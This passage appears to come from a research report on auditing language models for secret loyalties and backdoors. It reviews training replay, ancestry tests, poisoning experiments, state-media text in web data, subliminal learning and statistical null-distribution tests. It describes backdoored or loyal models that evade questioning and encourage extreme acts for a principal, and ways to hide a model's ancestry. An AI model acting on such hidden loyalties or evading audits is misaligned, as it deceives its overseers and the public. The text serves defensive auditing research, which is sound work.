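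As a result, one ordinary computer can replay a step that 48 data-centre GPUs performed. It works through each GPU's share in turn, adds the results in the original order and updates the weights. The outcome should match the published hash, whether the computer uses an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Gensyn proposes that many auditors each certify different steps. If they covered every step, the sampling problem would disappear. This would require enough people to take part and others to trust their certificates.

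Making the training exactly repeatable took about five times as much computing as ordinary software would have needed. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues used only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 had for a model of similar size. Open-1B scores worse as a result, and it is much too weak to stand in for a commercial chatbot. The audit covers only pretraining, and it relies on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations. If the library contained code that tampered with the training, a replay that used it would repeat the tampering, so a careful auditor would want to read the library's code or write a replacement.

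None of the larger models that could serve as references offers this guarantee. Donaghy and colleagues write that rerunning the published recipes for Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia produces weights slightly different from the originals. Gensyn has an interest in drawing that contrast, but the other research on hardware differences supports it. For these models, an auditor can currently expect, at best, a match within a tolerance.

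### What a matching rerun proves

An exact match on one segment proves that these data, in this order and with this code, turned the first checkpoint into the second. If every segment matches, from the random starting weights to the released file, then these data produced the released weights. A match within a tolerance is weaker evidence, and a sample of segments is evidence only for the parts of the run that the auditor repeated.

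Repeating a training run exactly does not prove that the data are harmless. If the published dataset contains thousands of articles that flatter one politician, a perfect rerun will reproduce the model's bias toward that politician. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that their audit lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which text the model was trained on, but still has to work out how that text affected the model. The auditor can also search that text for the cause of a preference without worrying that the real cause was in some other dataset.

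A failed match does not prove tampering. The auditor may have installed the wrong software version, or the developer may have mislabelled a file, as apparently happened with the Pythia model. The sensible next step is to ask the developer for the missing details and rerun the segment.

### Does the suspect descend from an open run?

Sometimes a suspect model turns out to be a fine-tune of a public model, whether or not its developer admits it. The auditor then has the suspect's true base model from a source the developer doesn't control. This removes most of the innocent difference, *a* − *b*, and lets the auditor subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's.

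*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can establish whether a suspect model descends from another, provided the auditor has the suspect's weights. A model's layers contain thousands of small computing units, whose order is arbitrary because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up with which function, and fine-tuning rarely changes this arrangement. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. Models with separate random starts pair haphazardly, so the auditor can calculate how likely the observed agreement would be by chance.

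Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs out of 210, including one in which the descendant had trained on 750 billion more tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues then trained two models on the same data, from different starting weights and in a different order, and the test did not clearly mistake them for related models. This follows from their definition of independence, which concerns only the starting weights. A model trained to imitate another's answers also counts as independent, so the test would not reveal a loyalty passed on that way.

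Somebody who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that compares how two connected parts of each layer line up. It works across different architectures and still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but it behaved as though it had one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

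Kuditipudi and colleagues' test requires only outputs from the suspect model, but it also requires the order of the possible ancestor's training data, which in practice limits the test to ancestors that are fully open. Language models retain recent training text slightly better than older text. The auditor takes a random sample of passages from the open model's training run, measures the probability the suspect assigns to each one, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passage's position in the run. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not show this trend. The same method also revealed the error in the Pythia documentation.

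The trend is weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but testing enough passages makes it clear. Among more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and Olmo models, the probability of such a strong trend arising by chance was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict text. Subtracting the probabilities given by a second, unrelated model removes the effect of some passages being easier to predict than others, which cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold. The test can work even when a company's service returns only text, because the auditor can estimate the probabilities from the replies.

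Both tests are worth running early because a positive result changes the rest of the audit. They are most likely to help when a smaller company or public body has built its product on an open model. A model that a large developer trained from scratch will normally test negative, and the auditor then has to compare it with a model that had a different starting point and different training data.

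## Could the open model itself carry a planted or inherited preference?

A reference model from outside the audited developer may have preferences of its own. An attacker may have planted text where the reference model's developer would collect it, the web pages in its training data may already favor a government, or another company's model may have written part of that data.

How much this matters depends on whom the preference favours. If the reference has picked up favouritism *c* towards the same principal that the suspect serves, the difference between their scores becomes

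*p* + (*a* − *b*) − *c*,

and the reference hides that much of the planted part, *p*. If it favours some unrelated politician instead, the auditor's test of this principal is hardly affected.

### Poisoned web pages

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that they could have altered 0.01% of either of two large public datasets for $60. They found that datasets built from periodic Wikipedia snapshots were also vulnerable, and warned the maintainers. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would have been about 0.27% of Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's first Olmo models.

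Those figures describe how much text an attacker could reach. The experiment with 250 malicious documents, mentioned earlier, tested how much an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other half, all with the two smallest sizes, used half or double that ratio. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, and every combination ran with three seeds. The backdoor was crude and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

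The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion training tokens. Olmo 3's 32B model had about 20 times more pretraining text than that, and it is an open question whether 250 documents would still be enough.

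There are two reasons not to be too alarmed about the reference model. First, the backdoor may not last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training, and a different backdoor they gave a Pythia model slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Second, gibberish is much easier to teach than loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's fine-tuning experiments, the model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply within 900 examples, while their narrow loyalty took more than 60 times as many. An outsider with a few hundred web pages is therefore more likely to have left a crude trigger in an open model than a loyalty, and a crude trigger would barely change a favouritism score because the auditor's questions are unlikely to contain it.

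### Web text that already takes sides

A dataset can lean one way without anyone attacking it. For example, governments publish a great deal of free news in many languages, while commercial publishers increasingly block crawlers.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset derived from the web archive Common Crawl. They looked for long runs of words shared with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

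To see what such text does, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an old open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less, which suggests that the scripting matters and not only the language or the subject. However, concentrating the articles at the end of training is a stronger treatment than mixing them in at 1.64% throughout, and they call the set-up an imperfect approximation.

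The problem extends well beyond China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 118 million articles from state media websites in FineWeb, another public collection made from Common Crawl. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under government control. In English, these articles make up only 0.2–0.6% of each crawl, but the share is large in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%).

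Controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. (These figures apply 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.) Because Li and colleagues searched by web address, they missed copies on other sites, which made up most of what Waight and colleagues found. Neither team counted corporate publicity, which would matter more to an auditor whose suspected principal is a company.

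A developer can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, describes screening its Russian data for state propaganda on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the opposing views. That choice is defensible, but an unfiltered suspect model might then look pro-Russian next to TildeOpen even if nobody had planted that preference.

### Answers that other companies' models wrote

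Ai2 made most of Olmo 3's post-training data by collecting questions and having other developers' models answer them. Ettinger and colleagues name those models in a table, which is more than most developers do. The table covers mid-training and the data for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version.

| Stage | Material | Model that wrote or rewrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Mathematical web text, 7.4 billion tokens | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) |
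| Mid-training | Quiz questions from Reddit threads, 5.9 billion tokens | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
| Mid-training | Questions on Wikipedia passages, 3 billion tokens | Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) |
| Mid-training | New reasoning examples, 1 billion tokens | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (OpenAI) |
| Example answers | Mathematics, code and precise instructions | Mostly QwQ-32B (Alibaba) |
| Example answers | General chat and safety | DeepSeek R1 |
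| Pairs of answers | The better and the worse answer | Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B |

Ai2 evidently saw a risk here. It removed example answers that mentioned other developers, and those whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Filters like these catch what their designers thought to look for, so they might miss a mild preference for, say, an American chief executive.

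Mid-training also puts other companies' text into the base model, so an auditor who replaced Ai2's post-training with their own would still inherit that text. To avoid it, they would have to start from the checkpoint before mid-training, which Ai2 also publishes.

### Subliminal learning

A preference can also pass between models through text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then often named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

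Cloud and colleagues saw this only when teacher and student started from the same model, and they had a mathematical reason to expect it. If the two models begin with the same weights, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any text also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. This isn't guaranteed if their starting weights are unrelated.

That is reassuring for Olmo 3, whose weights are unrelated to Qwen's or DeepSeek's, and some later experiments support it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between Qwen and Olmo models. An Olmo student trained on a cat-loving Qwen teacher's numbers named cats 1.7% of the time, against 1.5% before training, and the paper concluded that nothing had passed in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the hidden trait was skill at counting letters. A student of the same model as the teacher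 improved from about 27% to 60%, while a student from a different family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

But the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of students on small Pythia and Olmo models and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and Olmo, 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. The effect across unrelated models is therefore real but usually small, although one student with different weights and data order rose by 61 points.

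Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappears when the experimenter trains all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to too little training data. With 25,800 number lists, its student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% with full training, but full training also passed on the preference once there was far more data. Ai2's set of example answers has about 2.3 million entries, so full training may not block the effect, and the unrelated starting weights give an auditor better protection.

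Olmo 3 learned from ordinary answers, which have more room for a preference than number lists do. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which preferences did pass between different model families through ordinary answers, even after a filter had removed every answer that referred to the favoured subject. Later investigators found that the remaining text still held faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot by reading it. If Olmo 3 inherited a preference, the more likely route is probably that it learned to imitate slightly partial answers written by a Qwen or DeepSeek model. Olmo 3's training data is published, so anyone can search it for such answers.

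### What the auditor can do with the data

An auditor can start by searching the training data for the principal. The auditor lists the person's names, nicknames and companies in every relevant language, counts the documents that mention them, does the same for a few comparable people, and reads a sample from each set. The two studies of state media searched more systematically. Li and colleagues compiled 1,183 web addresses and pulled out every page that matched, which takes little work but misses copies at other addresses. Waight and colleagues used text matching, which finds copies, but only of articles the searcher already has.

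OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, takes an answer from an Olmo model and, within seconds, finds the long passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data, then displays the documents they come from. If the reference model praises a chief executive in the same words as a press release, the tool will probably find that release. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, and finding no match proves even less, because a model can learn a preference from thousands of documents that have no sentence in common.

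An auditor can also have a language model read the training data. This worked better for Lamerton and Roger than questioning their loyal models, which got past every questioning technique when the auditor did not know the principal. They drew 100 conversations from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These counts are tiny, but the trend makes sense, because false alarms make up more of what the monitor flags when less of the data is poisoned.

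Poisoned examples are far more dilute in pretraining data. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a monitor catches 90% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging one clean document in 10,000. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. That is too many for a person to read, though a second filter for the suspected principal's name might reduce them to a manageable number. Automated reading therefore suits post-training data better, because they are smaller and a given number of bad examples makes up a larger share of them. Lamerton and Roger also warn that subtler data could get past a monitor.

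With a fully open model, unlike one that is only open-weight, the auditor can then rerun part of the training without the doubtful documents. Souly and colleagues did something similar when they resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway point to study the effect of adding poisoned data. If the preference doesn't appear in the new run, the auditor has an explanation and a cleaner reference model. If it still appears, something else caused it, perhaps documents nobody found.

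### Does the reference have to be clean?

Searching trillions of tokens can't prove that they contain nothing harmful, but the auditor may not need that proof. According to an argument from software security, a corrupt reference is still usable as long as it isn't corrupt in the same way as the suspect.

A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into an executable that a computer can run. Compilers usually compile their own source, and Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a tampered compiler could pass its tampering on to each new version while the source stayed spotless. In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling:

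1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 won't match the suspect, because the unrelated compiler chooses different machine instructions. But it should do the same job, so when it compiles the source in step 2, the result should be identical to the suspect if the suspect hasn't been tampered with. This assumes that compiling the same source twice gives the same result. The second compiler can have bugs and even tampering of its own, as long as that tampering wouldn't affect this source in the same way.

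CleanGen, a defence against backdoors that Yuetai Li and colleagues published in 2024, makes a similar assumption about language models. As the suspect model generates text, a second model computes its own probability for each token. If the suspect's probability is many times higher, CleanGen discards the token and uses one from the second model. A token with probability 0.9 in the suspect and 0.01 in the reference has a ratio of 90, which strongly suggests an unusual cause. The second model may have a backdoor too, as long as the same attacker did not plant it. Against five kinds of backdoor attack, CleanGen let fewer succeed than five rival defences. It suits backdoors because the replies they trigger are very unlikely in a normal model. A loyalty that only made the suspect choose slightly warmer words might never produce a ratio large enough for CleanGen to replace a token.

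The principle carries over to language models, but the exact match that helps make Wheeler's method strong does not. For a compiler there is a single right answer, so one differing bit is a reason to investigate. Two clean language models will give different answers to almost any question, so a difference of 0.2 in favouritism may mean nothing. The exact replay of Open-1B comes closer to Wheeler's test, but it compares a published model with its own published data, and a closed developer publishes neither.

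A reference model should also be independent of the model being audited. Two teams can write compilers without sharing any code, but nearly all language model developers start with text from the same web. Olmo 3 takes much of its text from Common Crawl, and so does FineWeb, which the Apertus team drew on. Developers also train their models on the outputs of one another's models. An auditor examining a Qwen or DeepSeek model should therefore treat Olmo 3 Think as only partly independent of it, even though their weights are unrelated.

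### Three references

Suppose an auditor has three reference models, A, B and C. A university trained A on Common Crawl, then on answers written by Q, a popular chatbot. A public institute trained B on Common Crawl and on answers written by people. A publisher trained C on its own books and newspapers, then on answers from Q. The scores again measure favouritism, from 0 to 1.

| Where the favouritism comes from | Suspect | A | B | C |
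|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider edited the suspect's private data | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q favours the principal, and the suspect also learned from Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Web pages in Common Crawl favour the principal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The web, the newspapers and Q all favour the principal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the suspect is well above all three. That would still be true if A had a secret loyalty to somebody else, and in this sense a reference doesn't have to be clean.

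In the second and third rows, an auditor with only model A would see a gap of 0.1 and might dismiss it. An auditor with all three references would see that one disagrees with the others and could use its ancestry to trace the reason. The likely cause is Q's answers if B disagrees, or the web if C does. Averaging the three would hide which one disagrees.

In the last row every subtraction gives zero. The auditor can still see that all four models favour the principal, since 0.6 is a high score, but has no reason to single out the suspect. Somebody at the developer could have planted a loyalty of exactly this strength, or the suspect could have learned it from the same text as the other models, and the scores would be identical. Adding ten more reference models trained on the same sources wouldn't help, because they would also score about 0.6.

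An outside reference model is a good check on the developer's own staff, because they can edit the suspect model's private data but not anyone else's. It is a much weaker check on a government, or anyone else, who can fill the public web with text, because that text ends up in the training data of both the suspect model and most reference models. In that case, the auditor will probably learn more from reading the open models' training data than from comparing their scores with the suspect's.

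## How much do clean models differ from one another?

The invented examples so far have given each clean reference a single score, such as 0.1, and assumed that any clean model would score about the same. Suppose a suspect model scores 0.4 for favouring a company and the auditor's only reference scores 0.2. If clean models nearly always score between 0.15 and 0.25, the suspect's score is far above the normal range. If they score anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the suspect's score is ordinary and the auditor happened to pick a low-scoring reference. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, so the auditor can't tell them apart from the two scores alone.

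The auditor therefore needs to know how large *a* − *b*, the innocent difference between two models, tends to be. It comes partly from differences in the training recipe and partly from chance. The effect of chance is easier to measure, because a researcher can train the same recipe several times and change only the random seed.

### The same recipe with a different seed

The seed usually fixes both the random starting weights and the order of the training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. The copies differed only in their starting weights and data order. The researchers then built a system on top of each copy to identify whom a pronoun refers to.

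The systems' accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but their gender bias varied a great deal. Sellam and colleagues measured bias over 60 occupations, as the correlation between a system's lean towards "he" or "she" for each job and the actual balance of men and women in that job. The correlation was about 0.1 for some copies and 0.7 for others. Some of this spread came from training the pronoun systems, but much of it came from the seed of the underlying model. A researcher with only one copy could have reported a nearly unbiased BERT or a heavily biased one.

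That is a problem for an auditor, because favouritism towards a person or company is more like gender bias than like accuracy. Training pushes every copy towards correct predictions, but copies may still differ a lot in which way they lean when the text doesn't determine the answer.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that write text. They extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was again similar across seeds, but the models often gave different answers to the same question. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

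κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ between models with different seeds was about 0.5, where 1 means two models always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random picks among four options, two such models give the same answer only about 62% of the time.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had a spike in prediction error partway through, and their performance dropped. An auditor who trained a single replica at that size could have ended up with one of these runs, although the spike would have been visible in the training logs.

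Gender-bias scores varied widely here too, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable, with too few questions or poor ones, and that the models' real biases differed less than the scores. An auditor can fix an unreliable test by writing more and better questions, but if the models really do differ, the auditor will need more models.

Seeds also change the inside of a model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds, and found that 1–5% of neurons, the computing units in each layer, responded consistently to the same text across models. Researchers often look instead for features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons, but the features a tool finds also depend on the tool's own seed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained one such tool on the same Llama model with different seeds, and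 only about 30% of the features recurred.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammar, sentiment and topic from the activations, and these worked about equally well across seeds. Each model holds this information, but in a different place. An auditor therefore can't compare neuron 500 in one model with neuron 500 in another, and needs a method such as a crosscoder to match up the models' representations.

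All of these seed comparisons used small models except the one on Llama, which varied the tool's seed rather than the model's. It is still unclear how much the seed changes a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

### From a spread to a test

The null distribution is the spread of a test score among clean models. An auditor who knows it can report how often a clean model would score as high as the suspect, rather than just that the suspect scored higher than the reference.

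1. Fix the questions and the scoring rule before testing the suspect.
2. Score *n* clean models.
3. Score the suspect in the same way.
4. Count the clean models that score at least as high as the suspect, and call that number *k*.
5. Compute the p-value, (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

The p-value is the chance that a clean model would rank at least as high as the suspect did. A common convention is to take a result seriously at 0.05 or below.

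Privacy researchers developed a version of this to test whether a model had been trained on a particular person's record. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues proposed training "shadow models" to imitate the target model, using data the investigator controls. Because the investigator knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can learn how a model's outputs differ between those records and others. In later versions, the investigator trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target resembles.

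TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden triggers, applied the same idea to backdoors. It trained large collections of clean and backdoored models so that developers of detectors could measure false alarms as well as successes. Some of the clean models were a harder test for detectors than an ordinary untouched model because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, their training data contained the trigger but did not pair it with an unusual response. A detector that flagged such a model would be reacting to the trigger's presence in the data, not to a backdoor.

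An auditor of a large commercial model will find it much harder to assemble such a collection. TrojAI concluded that methods that inspect weights work best "on smaller models when reference sets are available" and perform much worse on large, complex ones.

### How many clean models are enough?

If the suspect model is clean and is in effect one more draw from the same population as the *n* reference models, it is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the test cannot give a p-value lower than that, however extreme the suspect's score.

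| Clean models | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 (one size of PolyPythias) | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 25 (the MultiBERTs) | 0.04 |
| 3,999 | 0.00025 |

A clean suspect will score higher than a single clean reference model half the time. An auditor who used one model each from Olmo, Apertus, K2 Horizon and Marin could get a false-positive rate no lower than 0.2, because a clean suspect would score higher than all four one time in five. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 clean models.

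The last row is for an auditor who doesn't know whom the suspect might serve. If the auditor tests 200 plausible principals, each at the 0.05 level, a clean model would fail about ten of the tests by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. The rank test needs at least 3,999 clean models to reach that threshold, far more than anyone would pretrain for an audit.

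An auditor can manage with fewer clean models by assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. Suppose that five clean models score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Their average is 0.20 and their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 0.08. A suspect that scores 0.60 is about five standard deviations above the average. After an allowance for the small sample, the p-value is about 0.005. That is still well above 0.00025, but the rank test could give no better than 1/6, or 0.17. However, the auditor is now assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond any clean score yet seen. The two failed runs among PolyPythias' ten are a reason to be wary, since an auditor who fitted a bell curve to the other eight would have had little warning of them.

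A better option for the 200 candidate principals is to combine the 200 tests into one. For each model, the auditor takes every candidate's score, subtracts the score that candidate usually gets from clean models, and keeps only the largest result. The auditor then checks whether the suspect model's result is larger than that of every clean model. Because this is a single test, 19 clean models are enough for a significance level of 0.05, plus a few others to estimate each candidate's usual score. The combined test is less sensitive, because a planted preference must exceed the largest of 200 chance fluctuations. It could therefore miss a mild preference that an auditor testing a single candidate would catch.

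This arithmetic assumes that a suspect model, if clean, would be a draw from the reference population, which is doubtful for a commercial model. A thousand replicas of Olmo trained with different seeds would show precisely how much models trained with Olmo's recipe vary, but a clean model trained on different text might still fall outside that range. Using models from several developers gives a more realistic spread, but there are few such developers, they share much of their web text, and several sizes from one family don't count as separate draws. A p-value from such a collection is better read as a rough guide than as an exact error rate.

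A score inside the clean range doesn't prove that the suspect model is clean either. The questions may never have triggered the behaviour, or the clean models may vary so much that a model with a real loyalty still scores within their range. Some backdoors can also be made undetectable in principle, so no test can rule out every one.

### Clean models trained at another speed

A study of fine-tuned models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), shows how a mismatched null distribution can produce false alarms. Khilar looked for trigger phrases without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain word, that word should score high.

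This ranking was nearly useless on its own. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave token rankings with a correlation of +0.78, so most of what the method measured came from the base model rather than from any trigger. Khilar therefore compared a handful of clean fine-tunes in pairs and calculated the average and standard deviation of each token's score. The suspect model's score for a token then counted only by the amount it exceeded what was normal for that token. In a test on three backdoored models, the adjusted scores ranked a trigger token first every time, while the raw scores never did. The final method ranked a trigger token first for 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two kinds of small model.

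The null distribution here used as few as five clean models. Five models make ten pairs, but the pairs share models, so they provide less information than ten independent comparisons would.

Khilar also used the same scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. The test took each model's highest score and set the alarm threshold at the largest value among clean models set aside for this purpose. This worked until the test included clean models trained with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false alarms.

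Rescaling every model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models before comparing them reduced the false alarms from two of six clean models to none. The method still caught every backdoored model in the experiment.

Khilar could fix the problem because the size of a weight change is easy to measure. The auditor of a closed model faces many more differences, in data as well as settings, and can't correct for those the developer never mentions. The spread among clean models also depends on the base model, so a threshold that is safe for one family may not be safe for another. Among clean fine-tunes of one small model, the size of the weight changes stayed within about 5% of the norm, while for another it ranged from roughly 40% below to 27% above.

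### Matched controls

A null distribution shows how unusual a suspect model is, but not why. The suspect might produce favourable text about a company because somebody planted a loyalty, or because its training data contained a lot about the company. A researcher can separate these explanations by building a matched control, a clean model trained like the suspect except for the behaviour in question.

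Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each of their five backdoors. They trained each control on the same prompts as the corresponding backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For example, one backdoor made the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Its control answered the same questions about Musk neutrally, so it had learned just as much about him but without the hostility.

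Most of the detections held up against the control, but two apparent successes did not. For the backdoors that inserted a fixed reply, steered the conversation to whales or disparaged Musk, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control.

- One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. In the version trained with a LoRA adapter, a comparison with the base model put words of refusal at the top of the list, which looked like a detection. The control ranked them just as high. The method had found that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which was true of both models.
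- Another method searched the weights for the trigger itself, and ranked it first or second for three of the backdoors. The controls ranked it high too. They had also learned to recognise the trigger, but it made them do nothing unusual.

Both would have passed as findings if they had been compared only with the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe that nobody had previously tested these methods against such controls. The trigger search may still be useful for finding candidates, if the auditor then checks whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

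They trained each model only once, so they did not measure how much the rankings change with the seed, and they advise readers to treat differences of a few places as ties. Their controls leave out one innocent case, a model that someone openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. The methods would probably flag that model too, because they show what fine-tuning changed but not whether anyone meant to hide it.

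Pairing models in this way can also reveal effects that variation between seeds would hide. Sellam and colleagues gave each of their 25 BERT copies extra training on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The copies ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards, so comparing one copy picked from each group could easily have suggested that the correlation had risen. Comparing each copy with itself before the extra training gave a p-value of 0.001.

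They then compared these models with 25 new ones, trained on the altered text from the start. The models were no longer paired, and a difference of 0.06 gave a p-value of 0.13. That calculation allowed for chance in both the seeds and the choice of 60 occupations. Allowing only for the seeds would have given a p-value of 0.005, and the result would have looked solid. An audit is subject to chance in both its models and its questions, so 19 clean models don't make up for having only a dozen questions.

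An outside auditor can't build a true matched control for a closed model without the developer's recipe, but can check the test itself on an open model. The auditor trains one copy on documents that favour a company and another on the same number of neutral documents about it. If the test flags both copies, it is detecting familiarity with the company and isn't ready for use on the closed model.

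### Swapping the name

Asking the suspect model more questions costs much less than training more clean models. The auditor can make the same request several times, changing only the name, from the suspected principal to comparable people or companies. Comparing the answers cancels out whatever the model does for everybody, such as being generally warm or ready to go along with the user.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments show why that matters. In the fully informed audits described earlier, their smallest loyal model looked loyal 40% of the time, compared with 70% for its untouched counterpart. A small model with weak safeguards will often encourage extreme acts on anyone's behalf, which can look like loyalty. The gap is also uncertain, because each model had only 20 conversations. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that wide would appear about 11% of the time.

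Swapping names gave a clearer answer. Lamerton and Roger questioned their loyal 7-billion-parameter model about the true principal and four other politicians, 50 times each. The auditor, who again knew both the principal and the circumstances that activate the loyalty, detected it in 18% of attempts with the true principal's name and in 4% to 8% with the others. A separate automated audit also distinguished the true principal from the other politicians on three of its four measures. When the automated auditor knew the name but not the circumstances, its results no longer distinguished the true principal from the others.

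The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for the true principal runs from 10% to 31%, which overlaps with those for the other politicians, which reach as high as 19%. The rank test also applies to names, and ranking first out of five gives a p-value of 0.2 at best. To reach 0.05, the auditor would need 19 comparison names, but can add them by asking more questions, without the extra training runs that 19 clean models would require.

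But a clean model may also describe one politician more favorably than another because the press did. Auditors can therefore run the same name swap on the clean models and compare the gaps in scores. The scores below are invented.

| | Suspected principal | Comparable people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clean models, on average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 0.2. Comparing the scores for the principal directly would have given 0.3, but 0.1 of that comes from the suspect being warmer towards everyone. The gaps should also vary less among clean models than the raw scores do, because general warmth no longer contributes. A narrower null distribution makes a smaller loyalty detectable. Lamerton and Roger's version of the second row is the untouched 7-billion-parameter model, which revealed no loyalty to the true principal in 150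 attempts under the same kinds of questioning with full information. The politician's ordinary reputation therefore doesn't explain the 18%.

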